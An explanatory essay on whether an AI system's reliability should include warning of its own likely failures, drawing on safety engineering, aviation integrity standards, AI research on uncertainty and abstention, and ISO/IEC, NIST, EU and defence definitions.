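# Does the reliability of an AI system include warning of its own failures, or only being right?

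## What do "accurate" and "reliable" mean when said of an AI system?

People want a machine to be reliable before they stop checking its work. The word has at least three meanings when applied to an AI system. It may mean that the system's decisions are usually correct, that the system keeps working as required for as long as people depend on it, or that it also warns them when it is likely to go wrong. Confusing these meanings does little harm in everyday talk, but the differences matter when AI systems read medical scans, steer cars or carry out office tasks with nobody watching, because an unnoticed error can then do far more harm than one that comes with a warning.

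Suppose two AI programs, A and B, check the same 1,000 medical scans for tumours, and each gets 50 wrong. Both give a verdict on every scan, but only B also flags scans as doubtful. It flags 100, including 40 of the 50 it got wrong.

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases. Both readers score 95%, so a hospital that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer one to the other. It would soon notice a difference in use, though. Nothing distinguishes A's 50 wrong verdicts from its 950 correct ones. B flags 100 of its 1,000 scans, and a radiologist who rereads those has a chance to catch 40 of its 50 mistakes. The other 10 are among the 900 scans B didn't flag.

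Each wrong verdict is a failure, an event in which the system doesn't deliver what it had to. This is close to the definition in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues meant to give several engineering communities a common vocabulary. They judge failure against what the system is for, and not just against its written specification, since the specification may be wrong. Course notes from CCSU (Central Connecticut State University), based on a software engineering textbook, define failure as a deviation from the specification, but add that users don't read specifications. If the contract for the scan readers promises 95% accuracy, both meet it, yet each still gives 50 wrong results. Avižienis and colleagues handle this by asking both whether the system failed on this occasion and whether its failures are more frequent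 or more harmful than its users can accept.

A silent failure is one that comes with no warning; engineers also call it unsignalled or undetected. A signalled failure is one that the system, or a monitor built into it, announces. So A leaves 50 silent failures, while B leaves 10 and signals 40. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent" differently, for a system that delivers nothing at all. In their sense, a scan reader that returns no results for an hour has failed silently, even though its users could tell from the empty screen that it had failed.

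Of the 100 scans B flagged, it had read 60 correctly. Those 60 flags are false alarms, or warnings of failure given when the system was working correctly. The term is slightly too strong here, because B marks scans as doubtful, not as wrong. A warning mechanism can also err by missing a failure, which B's did 10 times.

A system that flags a scan still gives its verdict. It can go further and abstain, which means giving no verdict. If the case then passes to a person or another system, that is called referral. The fallback is whatever takes over after a failure warning, such as a radiologist, a simpler program or a car's routine for stopping safely. A warning doesn't correct an error by itself. If the radiologist reviews B's 40 flagged errors and agrees with B's verdict each time, B's patients are no better off than A's.

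Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested a version of reader B on Dutch breast screening data. Their program gives a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its certainty about that assessment, as Radiology Business reported in *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%*. When certainty was high, the program alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Two radiologists read the rest. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the data included 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women, taken between 2003 and 2018. Radiologists' workload fell by about 38%, with no change in the rates of recall or cancer detection. But the test used old examinations, and the press release from the Radiological Society of North America included the caution "We're not there yet" about sending women home with no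 radiologist involved.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the clearest real example of two systems that score almost the same but fail very differently. It compares two of the company's chatbot models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answer | 75% | 26% |
| No answer given | 1% | 52% |

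o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The two models don't match A and B exactly, because gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains where B would answer and add a flag, and it loses points for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal paper that develops the argument of OpenAI's post, observe that most leaderboards grade an abstention as a wrong answer. An unsure model therefore loses nothing by guessing.

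Results from a Stanford laboratory suggest that accuracy and the ability to warn do not usually improve together, so measuring accuracy is not enough to assess both. The results, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cover more than 500 image-recognition models, some of them for classifying cancer. The team evaluated the models on five measures, including accuracy on familiar kinds of image, detection of images unlike anything in the training data, and the quality of the model's confidence estimates. Almost every change to the training improved one measure and did little for the others. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a loosely related task, which raised the combined score but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images.

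### What the warning is about

B flags individual scans on which its verdict is probably wrong, even though the program is running and the image is sharp. This differs from inoperability, the state in which a system cannot perform its function, as when the program cannot read scans at all because the connection to the scanner has dropped or the detector has failed. Self-diagnosis is a system's detection of its own faults, whether inoperability or likely errors.

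Software can often detect that a system is inoperable without having the right answer to compare against. The CCSU notes describe a common case, in which a program calls a remote computer that has failed without signaling it. The remedy is a timeout, in which the program waits for a fixed period and, if no reply comes, assumes a failure and starts its recovery procedure. Even a faultless timeout would catch none of the 50 scans that reader A misread, because all 50 verdicts arrived promptly and in the proper format.

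The two problems also need different fallbacks. If the AI reader stops working, someone has to take over all of its work until it is repaired, whereas a doubtful result means only that scan needs a second look, and the system can continue with the next one.

Some cases fall between the two. CSET gives the example of a tumour of a type absent from the training data. The scanner and the program both work, but the program has no sound basis for any verdict and would ideally flag the image as outside its range. In another brief, CSET describes a chatbot that shows a confidence score beside each answer and a self-driving car that sounds an alarm in a scenario it cannot handle. The score applies to one output, while the alarm is closer to a report of inoperability, even though every part of the car may be working.

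Partial loss of a sensor is harder still. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras, and it has a function for detecting when glare, dust or something similar has degraded their view. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether that function works. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. A camera pointed at a low sun still delivers a picture, so a check for a dead camera would find nothing wrong, and the software keeps steering by that picture. In some of the crashes FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or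 never detected it. The cameras' loss of sight was close to inoperability, but it led to an ordinary wrong output, with the car proceeding as if the lane were clear.

The case is open. NHTSA still describes the defect as alleged, and according to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection function might have affected three of the nine crashes.

### When the warning comes

An alert immediately before impact is formally a warning, but it comes too late to be useful. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, therefore asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. The driver is the fallback and needs enough time to look up, understand and brake. The letter adds that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known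 that FSD was impaired, or that it was their job to step in.

A warning can come before a system acts, while it is acting, or afterwards. An AI system that reads medical scans might reject a blurred image before analysing it, or stop partway when two stages of its analysis give conflicting results. Or an audit a year later might show that it missed a tumour. The hospital can then call the patient back and stop using the system on similar scans, but the audit can't prevent the harm caused by the year's delay. People often discover silent failures this way, through their consequences.

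Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, built an experiment around the same division. They gave AI agents 100 programming tasks and asked for estimates of the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task description and the existing code but could not run or change anything. During the work, it gave estimates when a quarter, a half and three quarters of the steps were complete. After the work, it reviewed the finished change. The same underlying model did the task and made the estimates, so that differences between the estimates would come from the information available and not from differences in ability between models.

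If the three estimates were good, a low estimate at the start would be a reason not to commit resources to the task. A drop in the estimate midway would be a reason to stop early or call in a person. At the end, finished changes with low estimates could go to a human reviewer while others went through automatically.

In that last use, a warning given after the work can still prevent harm because the change has not yet gone into service. This is consistent with the point about the audit. To prevent harm, a warning must come before the output takes effect, which may be well after the computation ends. B's flags can likewise prevent harm if the hospital holds back the flagged results until someone has reread them. If the results go straight to patients, the flags arrive too late, even though B produced them in the same second as its verdicts.

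How much time there is to catch an error depends on how the system is used as well as on the system itself. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish assistants, whose output a person approves before it takes effect, from autonomous systems, whose output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

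### Three definitions applied to the two readers

Under the correctness definition, reliability is how often the system's decisions are right. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a text from the Singapore Conference on AI, comes close to this when it calls for outputs that consistently meet a well-defined set of requirements. Readers A and B tie under this definition if B's flagged verdicts count as verdicts. If a grader treats them as unanswered, B has 890 right out of 1,000 to A's 950, and B looks worse despite having fewer silent failures.

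Under the continuity definition, reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. CSET quotes a version of it from the US standards agency NIST. Applying it requires knowing when the errors happened, which the example leaves out. Suppose A read 950 scans correctly and then, after a bad software update, got the last 50 wrong, while B made an error about once in every 20 scans throughout. Over the first 950 scans, A was the more reliable reader because it ran without failure. If the error patterns were swapped, B would be the more reliable one. Warnings count only if the requirement mentions them, and CSET raises the question of what "perform as required" means. If the hospital's contract obliges the reader to flag doubtful scans, A has been failing to perform as required since the first scan it should have flagged.

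On the failure-aware definition, reliability includes recognising and signalling likely failure. One of the tests Rabanser and colleagues set for an AI agent is "Can the system recognize when it is likely to fail?" By this standard, B is the more reliable reader because it is as accurate as A but has 10 silent failures to A's 50. The definition also needs some limit on false alarms, because a reader that flagged all 1,000 scans would have no silent failures but would leave radiologists to read every scan themselves.

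## How does safety engineering treat failures that are announced and failures that are not?

Engineers were building machines to detect and announce their own failures decades before anyone wanted AI to do so. They generally use "reliability" only for how steadily a system delivers correct service, and they measure separately how well it announces a failure. Almost every field has its own name for the second measure.

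### Reliability as one part of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. Reliability is one of its attributes and means "continuity of correct service". Availability is readiness for correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. The other attributes are the absence of improper changes to the system and how easily people can repair or modify it.

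Warning appears in the paper's classification of failures, not on that list. The classification covers what went wrong, whether the system signalled it, whether all users saw the same thing, and how bad the consequences were. Signalled and unsignalled failures both interrupt correct service, so they count equally against reliability, though a system that announces its failures may well be safer.

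A detector can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a failure, so engineers have to specify and count its failures as they do for other components. Avižienis and colleagues add that the detector also needs protection, and give "self-checking checkers" as an example.

Inside a system, warning and reliability are more closely linked. The paper distinguishes a fault, such as a broken memory chip or a programming mistake, from the error it causes in the system's internal state. A failure happens only when the error reaches the service users receive. If something detects the error first, the system can return to an earlier saved state or switch to a spare part, and users never notice. A component that signals its own failure may thus prevent the larger system from failing.

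Whether warnings count toward reliability depends on where one draws the system's boundary. As programs, scan readers A and B are equally reliable, with 50 wrong verdicts each. But if the system is the whole screening service, and a radiologist corrects all 40 of the errors that B flags, B's warnings make the service right more often. The service built on B then gives 10 wrong results in 1,000, compared with 50 for the service built on A.

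### Diagnostic coverage

Detection that works most of the time may still be too weak, so engineers needed a way to measure it. They use fault coverage, the probability that a system deals with a fault, given that one has occurred. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, credits Bouricius, Carter and Schneider's *Reliability modeling techniques for self-repairing computer systems* (1969) with bringing coverage into reliability calculations. *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, by NASA's Bavuso (1979), cites an earlier source, from 1967. Bavuso breaks coverage into detecting the fault, tracing it to the right unit and recovering from it. If any of these steps fails, reliability models usually count the whole system as failed.

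A small shortfall in fault coverage can make an outage much more likely. *Imperfect Fault Coverage* gives the example of a main server with a standby that takes over when the main one fails. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the other. With perfect fault coverage, service stops only if both fail, a chance of one in a million. Now suppose the switch-over works for only 99% of the main server's failures. The missed 1% adds a chance of 1 in 100,000, so the total is about eleven in a million. A better standby would hardly help, because in ten of those eleven cases the standby is working but the system doesn't switch to it.

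Diagnostic coverage is a narrower measure, the share of failures that the built-in checks detect, whatever happens next. SINTEF's *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research organisation, lists what such checks typically find: a lost signal, a reading that has drifted out of range, a valve in the wrong position, or two duplicate units that disagree. No self-test finds every failure; a pressure sensor with a plugged sensing line, for example, may have no internal fault and still not measure the pressure.

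SINTEF warns that the effect of a detected failure depends on the response to it. The diagnostic check may start a shutdown automatically, or it may only raise an alarm that an operator must act on. Two installations with the same diagnostic coverage can therefore differ greatly in safety.

The handbook also gives reasons to distrust the published numbers. Manufacturers often predict failure rates that are a tenth or less of what operators have observed. Some of the gap comes from optimistic estimates of diagnostic coverage. Another cause is that the predictions frequently count only hardware that wears out and omit systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or use. Most of an AI system's wrong outputs would be systematic failures, since nothing in the machine has worn out when a program misreads a sharp image.

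### Dangerous failures, detected and undetected

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as a sensor, a controller and a valve that together relieve a vessel before its pressure gets too high. Its general standard is IEC 61508. *TPK4120*, a university lecture summary (Vatn, 2022), explains that a protective system has to act when danger arises and otherwise leave the plant alone. The system may sit idle for months, so a failure can stay hidden until someone tests it or the plant needs it.

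The standard classifies failures by whether they are dangerous and whether they are detected. A dangerous failure leaves the system unable to provide protection. A safe failure does not, although it may shut down the plant unnecessarily. Either kind counts as detected if the automatic tests find it, and undetected otherwise. Dangerous undetected failures matter most, as a short calculation shows.

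Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians test the system by hand every τ hours and repair whatever they find. At time t after a test, the chance that the system has already failed is about λt, if λt is small. The average over the interval is λτ/2. With one such failure per million hours and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the system is out of action without anyone knowing about 0.44% of the time. Each hidden failure lasts 4,380 hours on average before the next test. With an automatic alarm and a one-day repair, the same failure would last 24 hours.

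IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. The levels are based on the average chance that a system won't work when needed if it is seldom used, and on the number of dangerous failures per hour if it is in frequent or continuous use.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
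| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The system in the calculation, at 0.44%, falls in level 2. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements* that critical railway signalling often has to meet level 4.

The standard also has a measure that gives explicit credit for detection, the safe failure fraction. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, give the formula, in which each term is a failure rate:

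safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

A dangerous failure that the checks detect counts as safe. The fraction limits which level a designer may claim. For a complex component with no backup, a fraction below 60% rules out any level, 60% to 90% permits level 1, 90% to 99% permits level 2, and 99% or more permits level 3. A smart sensor with a fraction of 85% can't serve alone in a level 2 system, so the designer has to add a second one.

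The safe failure fraction is the nearest that functional safety comes to putting warning into a single score, and it has a flaw that any similar score for AI could share. If a component has ten failures in some period and one of them is dangerous and undetected, its fraction is 90%. If a redesign makes it also shut the plant down needlessly 90 times in the same period, the fraction rises to 99%, although the hidden danger is unchanged. Lundteigen and Rausand caution against comparing products by the fraction, because it is a relative measure, and question whether and under what conditions a detected dangerous failure is "safe". In *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009), a journal article based on cases from the offshore oil industry, they accept that rules requiring backup may be necessary to make up for systematic failures, but call the safe failure fraction "an unnecessary concept".

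### A system that fails more often but gives warning

The scan readers were equally accurate, but the choice is harder when the system that warns also fails more often. Suppose System A fails once in 10,000 hours on average and detects none of its failures, while System B fails once in 1,000 hours on average and detects 99.9% of them. All the failures are dangerous.

| In a million hours of operation | System A | System B |
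| --- | --- | --- |
| All failures | 100 | 1,000 |
| Signalled failures | 0 | 999 |
| Silent failures | 100 | 1 |

By the continuity definition, B is ten times less reliable than A. Its silent failures, however, are 100 times rarer.

Which system is safer depends on what happens after a warning. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFH* describes two ways to count dangerous failures per hour. One counts every failure that ends the system's ability to protect. By that count, B has one per 1,000 hours, far too many for even level 1, the lowest safety integrity level. A also fails to meet that level. The other method excludes detected failures if the equipment responds by going to a safe state. B then has one per million hours, at the strict end of level 1, while A's figure doesn't change.

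Suppose instead that the plant keeps running while technicians repair the protective system. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example in which repair takes 24 hours and the plant needs protection about once a week. The chance that it needs protection during the repair is then 24/168, or about 14%. At that rate, about 143 of B's 999 signalled failures would leave the plant unprotected when it needed protection. All 100 of A's silent failures would do so, since nobody repairs them until the plant needs the system and it doesn't respond. Counting its one silent failure, B would do worse than A, by 144 to 100, despite its excellent self-diagnosis.

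B's advantage also depends on its diagnostic coverage being 99.9%. If the coverage were actually 99%, B would have 10 silent failures per million hours. At 90% it would have 100, the same as A, and would still fail ten times as often overall. Given SINTEF's warning about optimistic estimates, an engineer choosing B would first want evidence for the 99.9% figure.

### Accuracy and integrity in aircraft navigation

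Satellite navigation for aircraft separates correctness from warning more thoroughly than any of the examples so far. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has separate headings in its manual for accuracy, for integrity and time-to-alert, for continuity, and for availability. Accuracy describes how far the indicated position usually is from the true one. Continuity, as Navipedia explains, is the probability that a system available at the start of a phase of operation will keep performing as specified throughout it.

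In navigation, integrity is the measure that includes warning. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) quotes ICAO's definition of integrity as a measure of the trust that users can place in the information, including the ability to give "timely and valid warnings to the user (alerts)". IALA's *Integrity*, an entry in an international dictionary of marine navigation aids, defines integrity solely as the ability to warn users within a specified time. The word can be confusing because integrity in computing means freedom from improper alteration, and safety integrity in IEC 61508 means the probability that a protective system does its job.

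The two measures also cover different parts of the error distribution. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), civil aviation usually states accuracy as a limit that 95% of errors must stay within. Integrity requirements concern rare large errors and use percentages from 99.999 to 99.9999999. A system could easily meet its accuracy requirement and still be unfit to fly with if one error in 10,000 were enormous and came without an alert.

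Three numbers make an integrity requirement concrete. The alert limit is the largest position error the operation can tolerate without an alert. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the system going out of tolerance and the warning. Roturier and colleagues define the integrity risk as the probability of providing an out-of-tolerance signal without warning the user in a given period. Their paper lists the ICAO requirements, which become tighter as the aircraft gets closer to the ground:

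| Operation | Time to alert | Integrity risk | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| En route, least strict case | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour | 4 nautical miles | None |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour | 0.3 nautical miles | None |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach | 40 m | 50 m |
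| Approach with vertical guidance, type II | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach | 40 m | 20 m |
| Category I precision approach | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach | 40 m | 10 to 15 m |

The US road safety regulator's questions to Tesla about alert delays are, in effect, questions about time to alert.

An aircraft's receiver can't measure its position error and compare it with the alert limit, because that would require the true position. Instead, it calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. The receiver estimates the uncertainty from each source, including the satellites, the ionosphere and its own electronics, and combines these estimates into one standard deviation for the vertical position. For approaches with vertical guidance, it multiplies that standard deviation by 5.33, because a normally distributed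 error has a one in 10 million chance of falling outside the resulting bound. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable for that operation.

For example, a standard deviation of 6 metres gives a vertical protection level of 32 metres, which is within the 50-metre limit for a type I approach, so the approach can go ahead. A standard deviation of 10 metres gives a level of 53 metres, which rules the approach out even though the chance that the vertical error exceeds 50 metres is only about six in 10 million. Nearly every warning of this kind comes when the position is good enough. Aviation accepts frequent caution to keep silent failures very rare, and the effect shows up as reduced availability and continuity, where airlines and regulators can see it.

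The requirements exist to prevent the opposite case. If the receiver shows the crew a protection level of 32 metres while the true error is 60 metres, Navipedia calls this hazardously misleading information, because the system indicates that it is usable while the error exceeds the alert limit. An error of 40 metres would be merely misleading, since it exceeds the protection level but not the alert limit.

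The scheme depends on correct error estimates. The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, but Roturier and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may have different tails or a different centre. ICAO's experts looked for a general way to correct for this, found none, and left it to each system's designer to show that the estimates meet the requirement.

Faults in the ground equipment need a different defence. EGNOS, the European system that checks and corrects GPS signals, has two independent processing chains, one checking the other, which take their data from reference stations built by separate manufacturers. Its safety devices act automatically because the time to alert is too short for an operator to step in. Roturier and colleagues calculate the permitted chance of missing a failure by dividing the integrity requirement by the chance that the ground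 equipment fails. If the equipment failed once in 10,000 approaches and the requirement were one in 10 million, the monitor could miss one failure in 1,000. That is the same as System B's 99.9% diagnostic coverage, and here too, equipment that fails more often needs a better monitor.

*M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a national regulation that adopts ICAO's text, sets separate limits of this kind for GPS. It requires reliability of at least 99.79% at the worst-placed location. Another clause allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour that a satellite's range error becomes very large without an alert within 10 seconds. A third covers continuity. In that document, "reliability" does not include whether the user receives an alert.

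### When stopping is safe

A warning is useful only if there is something safe to do next. For many machines, the safe response is to stop, and engineers can often design the machine so that a failure stops it directly. SINTEF gives the example of a valve that loses its hydraulic supply. If the valve needs hydraulic power to move to its safe position, the loss is a dangerous failure. But if hydraulic power holds the valve out of that position, losing it makes the valve move there, so the failure is safe and no detector is needed for it.

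Designs of this sort are called fail-safe. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A railway signal that wrongly shows red delays trains, but one that wrongly shows green can cause a collision, so designers try to make the signal show red whenever it fails. Stopping still has drawbacks, and SINTEF mentions lost production, emissions from burning off gas, and the hazards of restarting the plant.

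A fail-silent system, to an acceptable extent, fails only by delivering nothing. Other parts of a larger system can easily detect such a failure, because a missing message means that the sender has failed.

Other systems cannot be safely switched off. An aircraft, for example, needs its flight controls until it lands. Walsch (2015), in *Part VI*, a set of lecture slides on safety architectures, calls a design fail-safe if its safe state is off and fail-operational if its safe state is on. A fail-operational system must therefore keep working after a failure, fully or in a reduced form. Avižienis and colleagues report that aerospace specifications often express this requirement as a sequence. "FO/FO/FS" means continued operation after the first and second failures, and a safe state after the third.

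The earlier ranking changes if Systems A and B run the flight controls on a 10-hour flight with no backup. A fails on about one flight in 1,000 and B on about one in 100, and B's warning is of little use to anyone on board, so A is the better choice. B becomes the better choice if each system has an identical spare that takes over when the first unit signals a failure. A never signals, so its spare never takes over and the aircraft still loses control on about one flight in 1,000. With B, the aircraft loses control if both units fail, which happens on about one flight in 10,000, or if the first fails silently, which happens on about one in 100,000. The pair of Bs is about nine times safer than the pair of As, so warning of failure matters even when the system can't stop, as long as there is a backup to switch to.

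Both pairs fall far short of the standard that Bavuso expected for computerised flight controls, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over 10 hours. Adding spares is not enough to meet it. In Bavuso's model of a NASA-sponsored flight computer, going from 8 memory modules to 10 made the whole system more likely to fail, because each added module could itself fail while the computer was recovering from an earlier fault. The model counted any such second fault as fatal, an assumption Bavuso calls conservative. A more forgiving model would favour the extra modules.

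Spares also share their design. Two identical computers seldom have the same chip fail at the same moment, but they run the same program. If that program is faulty, both can give the same wrong answer, and a monitor that compares them will not detect the error. Avižienis and colleagues therefore recommend separately designed versions where the faults to guard against are persistent design faults. Dionysius Lardner made a similar point in 1834, when he wrote that the surest check on errors was to have separate people do the same computation, preferably by different methods.

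## Which definitions of AI reliability include warning of failure?

Official definitions of AI reliability mostly cover steady service, sometimes mixed with correctness. Standards bodies and governments deal with warnings of failure under other headings, such as safety or human oversight. Safety engineers also use separate terms for steady service and for signaling its loss. Some researchers, however, now count warning as part of reliability. When a self-driving car detects that it can't cope and hands control to its driver, definitions that leave out warning count this as a failure, while those that include it count it as a success.

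### International standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish vocabulary that other official texts borrow. Their main AI glossary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A later clause describes a reliable system as one that provides the required predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly", according to ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a further standard.

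The words "intended" and "correctly" bring the glossary close to the correctness definition. They rule out a program that misreads every scan of a certain type in the same way, which would pass a test of consistency alone. A wrong verdict counts against reliability even if the program flags it. Referral is less clear, because if the hospital intends the program to pass on doubtful scans, then passing one on is intended behaviour.

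In a companion document, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022), the best-known definition of reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval", under given conditions. This is almost word for word the continuity definition. In both documents, controllability, which lets a person or another outside agent intervene in the system, is a separate property. The glossary also has a separate clause on predictability.

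A third standard, ISO/IEC 25059, divides the reliability of AI systems into maturity, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. Fault tolerance and recoverability are closest to warning because they concern what happens after something goes wrong, but a system can tolerate a fault and recover from it without alerting anyone.

In August 2024, ISO and IEC registered a separate project, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. It will cover methods for estimating how uncertain an AI system is, which are much of what a system needs to warn of failure. A developer could therefore follow a future reliability standard without consulting the one on uncertainty.

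The US standards agency NIST adopted the TS 5723 definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST adds that reliability is "a goal for overall correctness" in expected use over a given period, which can be the system's whole lifetime.

NIST discusses warnings mostly outside its passage on reliability. It puts real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down a system that isn't working as intended under safety, graceful degradation under resilience, and how an operator learns of a harmful outcome under transparency. The passage on reliability mentions detection only to say that people may have to step in when a system can't detect its errors. NIST is now revising the framework, so this arrangement could change.

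### A standard for assessing AI reliability

In August 2024 an ISO/IEC working group circulated *Outline for Form 4*, a plan for a standard on assessing AI reliability. The group defines a system's reliability level as a measure of "failure free operation for specified period of time under stated conditions". Assessors would collect a log of past failures, fit a statistical model to it and estimate how likely the system is to run without failure. The group says such an assessment does not determine whether an output is "factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust".

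That definition seems to require continuity but not correctness, yet one of the group's own examples doesn't fit. In it, an AI agent reads users' email and calendars and proposes client meetings, but sometimes misidentifies the participants or calendar entries and proposes meetings that overlap or are wrong in some other way. The group calls this "a reliability failure", although the agent is running normally and only its answers are bad.

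The two statements are compatible if the assessor only counts failures and uses the count to estimate future ones, while somebody else decides what counts as a failure. On that reading, the person who keeps the log decides whether to count a failure the system warned of, because the definition doesn't specify it.

The formal proposal followed in October 2024, with a plan running to May 2027. The project is now numbered TS 25570, and its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, shows that the project had reached only the working-draft stage on 27 May 2026. The outline is therefore evidence of how one group of experts thinks about reliability, but ISO and IEC have not yet agreed on a standard.

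### Law and defence policy

Governments ask for reliable AI more often than they define reliability. ISO/IEC's 2024 proposal lists ten national and regional documents that mention it. Australia, for example, asks that AI systems reliably operate according to their intended purpose throughout their lives, which leaves open whether that purpose includes asking for help.

The European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, does not define reliability. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep performance consistent throughout the system's life. Warning of failure comes under its provisions on robustness and human oversight. Under Article 15, robustness may come from technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", and the preamble gives the example of a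 mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system encounters certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to detect anomalies, override outputs and stop the system.

A provider could thus cite a safe stop as evidence of robustness. But neither article plainly requires a system to flag each doubtful output. A scan reader like A, which never flags anything, might therefore comply if it were accurate enough and its overseers had other ways to spot problems.

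None of these duties applies yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk deadlines moved to August 2028. Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act is also expected to take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time.

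The US Department of Defense separated reliability from failure detection more clearly in the ethical principles for AI that it adopted in 2020. A "reliable" system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. A "governable" system must be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and there must be a way to disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. A drone that detects that its camera is blinded and turns back therefore shows that it is governable, but its reliability depends on how it performs in tests of the job it was built for.

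The UK Ministry of Defence similarly separated reliability from human control in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", which the ministry explains as performing as expected within acceptable limits that it regularly reviews. Human control comes under another principle, responsibility.

### Definitions from researchers

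The philosopher Juan Durán holds a correctness view called computational reliabilism, which he and Nico Formanek set out in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argue that a person is justified in believing the output of a computer process that nobody can fully inspect if the process is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. The idea comes from a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it results from a process that usually yields true beliefs.

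On this view, scan readers A and B seem equally reliable, since 95% of the verdicts from each are true. The result changes if the process includes the radiologist. A radiologist who believes everything A reports ends up with 95% true beliefs. A radiologist who sets aside B's flagged verdicts and believes the other 900 ends up with 890 true beliefs and 10 false ones, or 98.9% true. So warnings count toward reliability even on a pure correctness view, once the process includes a person who heeds them.

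Zhao, Huang and colleagues take a statistical version of the correctness view in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). They express reliability as the probability that an image classifier or similar program misclassifies an input it receives in use, and a warning flag does not change that probability. Unlike accuracy on an ordinary test, this measure gives common inputs more weight than rare ones.

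In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), Hong and colleagues argue that time sets reliability apart, because the system must perform its designed function for the intended period. The ISO/IEC working group defines reliability in nearly the same words and lists an earlier version of this paper among its references.

The same list includes *Plex* (2022), in which Tran and colleagues define reliability much more broadly. They expect a reliable model to predict well, handle uncertainty (for instance, by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong), cope with unfamiliar data, and adapt to new tasks. The working group cites the paper but leaves uncertainty out of its own definition.

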